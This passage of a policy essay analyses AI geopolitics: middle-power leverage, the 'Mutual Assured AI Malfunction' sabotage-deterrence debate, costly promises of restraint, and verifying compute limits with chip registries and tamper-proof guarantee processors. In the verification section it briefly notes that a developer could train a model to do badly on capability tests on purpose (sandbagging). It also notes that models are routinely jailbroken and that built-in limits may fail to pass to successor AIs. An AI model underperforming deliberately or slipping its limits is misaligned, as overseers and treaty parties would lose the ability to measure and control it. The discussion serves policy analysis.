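The coalition would also need American chips while trying to become less dependent on the United States. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, impose tariffs or use its security alliances to discourage members. The State Department's draft wording about "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover a group that has nothing to do with China. This is a serious weakness because the coalition would be most exposed in its first years, before it had built replacements for what Washington might withhold.

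### Machines, memory and markets

A government that cannot replace American technology might still make Washington hesitate to withhold it by supplying something Americans cannot do without. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the value of this leverage depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington will have the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. An open-weight backup would then be a poor substitute, and a country would need such leverage. The paper concludes that this leverage is useful in almost every scenario it considers, and most useful in the worst ones.

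Europe's best asset is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which need German optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. TSMC also tests new chip designs at imec, a Belgian research centre, according to CEPA's *Europe Doubles Down on Semiconductor Strengths*. But if the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, those already in use would keep making chips until they needed parts or servicing. The halt would first hurt TSMC, Samsung and their customers, and so would harm Taiwan and South Korea before the United States. ASML also uses American technology, which gives the United States a way to retaliate against it.

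South Korea could act faster. Nvidia's main AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, so a South Korean embargo would delay Nvidia's deliveries as soon as existing stocks ran out. But Samsung and SK Hynix need American chipmaking tools, and South Korea relies on American troops to help deter North Korea, so a threat that put that protection at risk would be hard to believe.

Access to its market gives Europe more flexible leverage. Since December 2023 the EU has had an "anti-coercion instrument", a law that allows it to restrict imports, services and public contracts if another country puts economic pressure on a member. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to use it in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. Trump dropped the threat within days, before the EU had acted. The prospect of EU retaliation may have persuaded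 him, though falling share prices and talks with NATO could also explain his decision. The law would be hard to use against American cloud companies, because their European customers would have few alternatives. These companies had more than 80% of Europe's cloud business in 2025, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site.

Riccardo Bosticco, an economic security researcher, thinks Europe should build on these strengths. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race* quotes him calling full technological sovereignty a "costly political endeavor" and recommending "strategic indispensability" instead. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Bosticco (2026) argues that to outcompete China, the United States should offer its allies a stake in future technology and stop exploiting their dependence.

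Brookings warns against treating these assets as a way to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to present mutual dependence as a reason for everyone to show restraint. Open threats would probably backfire while Europe has so few substitutes. But leverage that nobody is prepared to use will not restrain anyone, so the Dutch and South Korean governments would need at least the legal power and political support to act. The Netherlands would also need to keep control over its own export licences, which Washington has repeatedly pressed it to tighten.

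### Would separate systems be less stable?

Chatham House objected in 2026 that separate national systems raise costs and create new instability. If ten countries each spend $1 billion on a general-purpose model, they get ten small models that probably do much the same things. They could instead pool the money to train one far larger model, or buy or download an existing one and spend the savings on something else.

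Fragmentation could also make conflict more likely. If more countries train frontier models, more competitors could be tempted to neglect safety. Countries that share fewer systems have less to lose by sabotaging one another's. A leading power that expects to lose a chokepoint has a reason to use it while it can, much as a declining state may prefer to fight before it weakens further.

Supporters of independence can reply that dependence also creates instability. A government that already runs a second system would not have to shift military planning off a foreign cloud at the start of a crisis, a move that would alarm its supplier's government. It also has less reason to panic when a supplier threatens it, and less need to ask a rival power for help.

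The objection is persuasive against copying the whole AI stack in every country, and against national models that exist mainly for prestige. It is much weaker against backups, common technical standards and contracts that let customers move their data, which cost far less and do not require anyone to stop trading. Most national programmes are also unlikely to add to a race for superintelligence, because they lack the computing power to compete.

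Many of the new national systems will still depend on the same suppliers, since they will run on Nvidia chips made in the same Taiwanese factories. If a dozen governments also keep the same open-weight model as a backup, a hidden flaw in it could disable all their emergency systems at once.

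## Whether threats of sabotage or promises of restraint could keep the peace

Backup suppliers and home-grown models help a country that loses access to a service, but they would do little for one whose rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fear of that advantage could lead the threatened country to launch a preventive attack. There are two opposite proposals for keeping the peace. Under one, each power threatens to sabotage any project that might let a rival dominate it. Under the other, the leading power convinces its rivals that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival.

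### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They expect a state that feared a rival's project to move from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or their power stations. Since every government would know this, none would start a project it expected to lose to sabotage. The stalemate would delay superintelligence and give governments time to negotiate inspections.

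The scheme works only if AI projects stay exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, under which the superpowers deliberately left themselves vulnerable. Governments would similarly agree not to fortify their largest data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

It is unclear how much of this is forecast and how much is advice. The paper says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while a TIME article by the same authors, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that they expect it to "become the default regime". The difference matters because a threat cannot deter a government that is unaware of it.

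Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could keep the peace only if states could detect a bid for dominance in time, roughly agree on what counts as one, stop it, and keep the resulting fight small, and critics doubt that states could do any of these.

### Drawing a red line and watching it

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

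In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a country could approach this line without taking any single step that justified an attack. He points out that AI's contribution to research grows gradually. If AI made research 10% faster each month than the month before, research would be almost ten times as fast after two years, yet no month would look like an emergency. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a finished model with further training and better software. Foreign spies would know less than the developers, and they would struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, because a model built to write commercial software is also useful for AI research.

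Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. It could instead threaten something else its rival values until the rival lets inspectors in, but he expects states to resist that as blackmail. Jason Ross Arnold made poor visibility his central objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might hide data centres or spread the work across many sites.

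In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that governments with such poor information would study each other's AI with near-paranoid attention. The result, they write, could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that, by most forecasts, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by bringing down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any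 race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

The comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone notices a blackout, while a company can hand its research over to AI without anyone outside knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race itself creates much of the danger, but a mistaken estimate does more harm if governments have a policy of attacking based on it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in one place. Other states could see those activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But the limit would delay many of AI's benefits, because it would stop harmless frontier projects along with dangerous ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since proposed halting dangerous advances by agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

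### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which works by making an action likely to fail, rather than on deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down, because developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted them, though he admits the sample is small. Rehman and colleagues also argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

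Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem with threats of sabotage. A government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it may have little to lose by trying to build it.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, the project to achieve it costs 5, and sabotage would defeat the project 90% of the time. The government would still gain 5 on average by going ahead (10% of 100, minus the cost). Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to turn that into an average loss. If each successful sabotage also did 10 worth of damage elsewhere, the average gain of 5 would become a loss of 4, and the government would hold back. Punishment can thus make up for unreliable sabotage, but it also makes a wider war more likely.

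A larger prize makes deterrence harder still. According to a Lowy Institute article, if the winner takes everything, even the risk of a shared catastrophe will not stop governments from racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja now describe the aim as delaying superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

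A delay caused by sabotage would give rivals more time to bargain, but it would narrow the gap between them only if it set the leader back more than the others. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the attack, so the threat might stop working as a deterrent when they needed it most.

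### Keeping the fight small

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM lacks most of them. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who fired and can almost certainly hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards because MAIM relies on the threat of acting first, rather than on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. They argue that a saboteur does not have to survive an attack first, and that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody would ever learn who was responsible.

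The target of sabotage can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Washington could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while protecting those projects and hiding their progress. Chinese leaders might then decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney accept that this would be risky for the United States, but do not think it obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

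Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for superintelligence as the real act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect other people to come to agree, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but companies currently train AI models openly and legally, and most governments would treat a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. A state that resorted to sabotage before opinion changed would look like the aggressor and give its victim a reason to retaliate.

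MAIM also fits two leading powers better than it fits other states. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the results.

### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr's own proposal reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would make such attacks less rewarding by dispersing, hiding and protecting important facilities. They would also monitor each other's progress closely and try not to fall far behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first, while peace then depended on forces that could survive a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger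 and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry resilient, so that the United States can deter a conflict without interrupting its own progress.

The two camps disagree mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete control or its rivals a strong reason to strike. But if an intelligence explosion did happen, strong defences would protect the leader while it extended its lead.

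Rivals might also attack before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. A government that began digging would give its rivals several years' notice that they would lose the ability to attack it successfully.

### Making a promise costly

Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint by continuing to develop AI while convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's offer to guarantee China non-interference after an American victory, which is a promise of this kind with nothing to back it up.

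Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust promises of restraint, and that American promises would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this argument rules out trust without considering how a government might earn it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also requires some trust, since a government will stop a threatened project only if it believes that stopping will prevent sabotage.

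Patell and Guest draw on research by the political scientists James Fearon and Kai Quek on how governments can make their intentions believable by accepting costs. The table gives an AI example of each kind of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the leading state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
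| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | An expensive research programme to make AI models refuse to help attack other countries |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | A permanent staff that checks each new government model for the same refusals |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips placed in another country, which could seize or destroy them |

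#### A pledge that reassures nobody

Suppose the United States publicly pledges never to use AI to dominate China, and would lose 10 in trade and reputation if it broke the pledge. Dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American leader but nothing to a restrained one. Each country would lose 20 in a war now, and China would lose 100 under American domination.

An aggressive leader who gained the power to dominate China would be 90 better off after breaking the pledge, so would break it. Until then, that leader would gladly make the pledge, because they would lose nothing by keeping it and it might prevent a Chinese attack. A restrained leader would make the same pledge, so it would not help China tell which kind of leader it faced, and China would know that an aggressive one would break it. The pledge would bind an aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking it were at least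 100.

Sunk costs do not solve the problem, because an aggressive leader would accept any cost that a restrained leader would. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 20 for reassurance that prevented the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and keep its chance of dominance. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work, because the leader loses the deposit only if it breaks the promise, but the deposit would have to be worth at least 100.

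#### If dominance is only 5% likely

If China were certain of American domination, it would choose a war with a loss of 20 over domination with a loss of 100. If it thought domination only 5% likely, its expected loss from waiting would be 5, so it would not attack. The pledge would be as weak as before, and an aggressive leader, however unlikely, would still break it. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival stays at peace as long as the probability of domination is no higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, here 20%.

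A promise of restraint also doesn't have to reassure China as much if China doubts that the United States will gain the power to dominate. If China were certain that the United States would gain that power, it would hold off only if it put the chance of an American leader using it at 20% or less. If it thought the United States had an even chance of gaining the power, it could tolerate a 40% chance of its use. Measures that could never prove American restraint might still lower China's estimate of that chance from 50% to 35%, which would be enough to prevent a war in the second case.

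China might also expect to catch up, as Patell and Guest point out, so a promise would only have to hold until the balance of power changed.

Doubt about whether the American project would lead to domination is less likely to prevent sabotage than war. If China could reliably stop the project with a loss of only 2, even a 5% chance of domination would justify sabotage. But adding the one-in-ten risk of nuclear war from the earlier sabotage example would raise China's average loss to about 11, and it would be better off waiting.

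Doubt about whether AI can give anyone dominance is reassuring, but governments may not be reassured when they are unsure what a rival is hiding. Kreps warns that they may assume the worst about progress they cannot see. In the example, secrecy that raised China's estimate of the chance of domination from 5% to 25% would be enough to cause a war.

### More power and new leaders

A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore most penalties for breaking a promise. Even without one, the United States could easily afford to lose some trade if AI made its economy many times larger. American voters might not object to a broken promise to China if they thought they had gained from it. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a leader might rather outgrow its rivals peacefully than rule them as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough to make a pledge believable.

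A sincere promise can also fail because a successor has to keep it. Suppose that the current president would never dominate China, but that each election has a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive leader to power. The chance of at least one such leader is 19% after two elections and 27% after three. If China were certain that the United States would gain the power to dominate and thought that any aggressive leader would use it, the highest chance of such a leader it could accept would be 20%. It could therefore accept the risk over two elections but not over three. The current president might also change once complete dominance was within reach. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because each meeting gives China more evidence about the people in charge.

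Patell and Guest suggest making the promise harder for one person to break. Washington could appoint officials with a record of restraint, publish rules for the government's use of AI and give Congress more control over attacks. The details of that control would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might last only hours and involve no soldiers. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can also limit notice of covert action to eight members of Congress.

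New rules of this kind carry a risk, because if a government suddenly restricts the use of AI-designed weapons, its rivals may think it is about to have them.

### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make domination impossible or nearly impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refused to use those abilities even if the government ordered it. If rivals could be sure of this, they would not have to guess what a future president might want.

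Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that limits on an AI system will hold, and users still regularly jailbreak AI models. Rivals would have to confirm that the limits worked in every powerful AI system they knew about, and that the United States had no secret ones. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used to build them. A ban broad enough to prevent this would block much useful research.

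The limits would also have to carry over from one generation of AI to the next. If AI systems helped design their successors, each would have to refuse to build one without the same limits. Limits that nobody could remove could be dangerous, because they might be badly written, and developers may need to change an AI's goals after discovering a mistake.

Patell and Guest also consider placing limits on weapons. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack. It would have to detect correctly whether an attack had happened, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that switched itself off on entering a certain country would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its own location. But rivals would still have to check that the owner had no unrestricted missiles.

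A government could instead arrange an automatic penalty for itself, such as the loss of power to important military data centres if it struck first. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return if a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions. But penalising Iran is much easier than penalising a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

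Chips held abroad may be the most practical of these ideas, because the United States could go on using them remotely. They would have to stay abroad. Otherwise, an aggressive leader could wait to get them back before breaking the promise. They might also lose their value as a deposit if AI made chips cheap and plentiful. A very powerful United States might try to recover them by force, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

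### Which conditions hold in late 2026

Some of the conditions for MAIM to work are partly met. Governments can find the largest data centres by satellite, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax. But the leading American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so a rival cannot judge its position from the products on sale. Washington and Beijing have no publicly agreed red line for when each would attack, though they have agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence where they could discuss one. There is also little public evidence that sabotage would do more than delay a well-funded project.

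Promises of restraint start from a better position than threats of sabotage, because the uncertainty they depend on already exists. In February 2026 Mazarr found that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. He added that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw AI as a gradual competition and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. A modest promise might therefore be enough for now, but Washington has done little to offer one. Its AI Action Plan aims for dominance, and China has seen the United States withdraw from its agreement with Iran. The US government could promise not to attack Chinese AI projects, or publish limits on its military use of AI, without waiting for new technology.

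Those measures would work only while China doubted that AI could bring dominance. If an American company visibly began an intelligence explosion, China would have the clear warning that MAIM lacks today, and promises that are easy to make would no longer satisfy it. Threats of sabotage would then be easier to believe, and China would be more likely to carry them out.

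## Whether rivals could agree on limits and check them

Governments could also agree to limit AI, rather than rely on threats of sabotage or on a rival's promise of restraint. Each side would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

Nuclear arms control dealt with part of this problem by counting. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. They did not need to know how the warheads worked, and software updates could not increase the number. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". A chip can serve civilian or military purposes, and better software can make a finished model more capable on the same hardware.

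An agreement could limit the number of chips a country owns, the computing power used to build any one model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. Chips are the easiest of these to check. Rivals worry more about what models can do and how people use them, which are much harder to check.

### Counting chips and watching buildings

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
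| Chip registry | How many AI chips factories have made and where they went | Smuggled chips, secret factories and what owners do with their chips |
| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips on a site and how they connect | Undeclared sites and the purpose of the software |
| Satellites and energy records | New buildings, cooling equipment and heavy electricity use | Small or disguised sites and the purpose of the computing |
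| Devices built into chips | Where chips are, how much computing a model took and how it scored on tests | Chips without the devices and abilities that the tests do not reveal |

A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to a data centre. TSMC makes most of these chips, so inspectors would have few places to start, but even small gaps in the registry would matter. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents into China. If inspectors later found 95% of them, the other 33,000 could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

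Those 33,000 chips and their cooling would draw around 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. Analysts with satellite images would probably spot a new data centre of that size in open country. But a government could hide the chips on an industrial site, since a large aluminium smelter uses several times as much power, or spread them over several towns. Even if a data centre were known, no one could tell from electricity records alone whether it was training a forbidden model or serving customers.

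Inspectors on site could learn more, but they might have to examine the code and data to confirm what a training run was for. That would reveal a leading state's methods to its main rival. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this much openness could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology between rivals.

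Limits on computing also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then two years into a treaty, a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁶ operations and still train a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty based on chips could give states more time, but they would have to keep lowering the limits, and it might eventually stop working.

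### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In a report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and colleagues propose using the chips themselves to check compliance, so that no foreigner has to read the code. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would run openly published software and sign its reports with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

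Suppose a country has promised not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing. The guarantee processors in its data centres would record the work their chips did on a model and combine the records. The other country would receive one signed statement that the total was below the limit, without learning the exact total or anything about the training method.

The same devices could prove roughly where a chip was, how a model scored on a test, or that developers had used a training technique both sides considered safe. Governments could also use the devices to enforce rules, for example by halting a training run if the model passed a certain level of ability.

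Proof about a model's abilities would only be as good as the tests, and a developer might train its model to do badly on them deliberately. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The devices might confirm that no such training happened, but it would be hard to do that without revealing the developer's secrets.

#### Could someone tamper with the devices?

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes that foreign observers watch the factories, independent laboratories test every guarantee processor, and experts take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would rise to more than 99% for 5,000 devices but fall below 10% for 100.

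Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training programme, which needs thousands of chips, but a poor one against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for and report cheating, as these agencies do with nuclear programmes.

#### Keeping a balance of power

Petrie and colleagues suggest three ways in which the devices could make a rival less afraid of an AI leader.

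The leader could give the rival its best model to run on protected chips that the rival controlled. Unlike with a hosted service, the leader could not monitor the rival's use or cut off its access, but the rival could not copy the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. This would be a real concession, though it would cover only the models already handed over, and the leader could still keep its next model to itself.

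States could also prove that a new system lacked abilities that would threaten others. But they would first need a complete list of such abilities, which Petrie and colleagues think would be hard to write in advance.

The strictest option is to design the chips to block any large training run that several governments have not approved, so that Washington and Beijing could each veto the other's biggest projects. This comes closest to solving the commitment problem, because neither would have to trust the other's future leaders as long as the controls worked. It would also let a rival stop research in the United States, which no recent American government has shown any sign of accepting.

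#### Who controls the updates

Guarantee processors would need regular updates to fix security flaws and change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working if it did not receive an update about every three months. Whoever issued the updates could then withhold them to shut down other countries' data centres. This could stop all of a country's computing capacity within about three months, whereas a ban on new chips takes years to wear it down.

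Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc could hide a flaw in the design and use it to restrict the other's chips. They would prefer the rivals to design the system together and justify each choice. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules for itself, but either might still be able to stop the chips by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie also describe baseline rules that would apply when governments could not agree on new ones, which would make it harder for one bloc to use an update against the other.

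Countries outside both blocs would have to hope that the blocs did not collude. They would have more protection if a broad group of states had to approve each change.

Beijing already distrusts American chips. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If only Washington required guarantee processors, Chinese buyers would have good reason to see them as a more precise form of export control.

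#### Readiness

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is feasible, but say early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. Companies already sell chips that encrypt data while processing it, because customers want to protect their secrets. When the report came out in April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work across several processors at once, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

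Even a perfect guarantee processor would not cover AI chips already in use. If every new chip had one from 2028 and chips lasted five years, the last chips without one would wear out around 2033. Until then, governments would need registries and inspections for the older chips. A simpler device that proved only a chip's location could be ready sooner, but it would help the United States enforce its export controls without giving China any assurance.

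### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side offered a way to check this. The statement also covered only the final decision, so a president could still have just minutes to respond to an AI warning of incoming missiles. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials in a crisis may rely too much on AI advice. They also doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge, since automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground.

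Trump and Xi met once in 2025, in South Korea, where they agreed the trade truce but nothing substantial on AI. They met three times in the first 11 months of 2026. In September, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

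The United States and China did not settle on a name for the talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the old term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore does not necessarily mean that the talks are about AI that far surpasses humans.

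On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would be a useful first step towards verification, because governments cannot agree on limits to models' capabilities until they agree how to measure them. However, China's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later does not mention such a comparison.

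After that meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is mostly American. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, but it reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

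Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or approves a whole campaign and lets machines do the rest. Checking compliance would be hard even with a clear definition. Petrie and colleagues speculate that guarantee processors in drones could one day prove what limits the drones' software contained, but an army could replace the chips when war began.

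The incident channel is more concrete and needs less trust. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* for regular contact before an emergency.

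None of this limits how far ahead either country may get. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain. The two governments have so far tried to make their competition less accident-prone, which could prevent a war that neither wants but would not reassure a government that feared losing the competition.

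### Wider forums

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in 2023. China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance the following month.

| Body | Members | Powers | Concentrated control or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Reviews evidence on civilian AI | Can study both |
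| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discusses civilian AI | Both, including poorer countries' access |
| REAIM summits | Governments that choose to attend | Issue non-binding principles | Only military use |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join, including Kazakhstan | Aims to coordinate development, rules and technical standards | Access to AI, but not China's own control over supply |

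The UN bodies have the broadest membership but the least power over AI companies and armies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States one of the two against. The panel can tell governments what researchers know, much as the UN's climate panel does, but it can't demand a company's data or inspect a data centre. It could still be useful if its reports gave governments a shared estimate of how fast AI was improving, since mistaken estimates are one cause of preventive war.

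Support from the two leading powers for the military summits has fallen. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed the summit's blueprint but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. The principles may still shape how smaller armed forces buy and use AI.

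China's organisation deals more directly with unequal access, in line with Beijing's wider complaint about technological monopolies. It could help members find training, equipment and a second supplier, which would weaken American control over those members. But it is too new to have much of a record, and a member that came to rely on Chinese equipment would still depend on one powerful state.

The division between civilian and military forums leaves a gap. A company might train a model for office work that also turned out to be the best hacking tool in the world. The UN bodies would treat it as a civilian product, and the military summits would consider it only once armed forces wanted to use it. None of the four forums has the power to limit the lead of the model's owner.

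A treaty to fill this gap would need American support. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Sharing the benefits or building AI together

Some proposals would make one state's lead less frightening by sharing its benefits. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China would do this, and protected chips could go further by giving other countries lasting access to a model. Other writers want states to develop advanced AI together. Miles Brundage has outlined a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Rendall and colleagues also describe proposals to concentrate advanced research in an international monopoly, like the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

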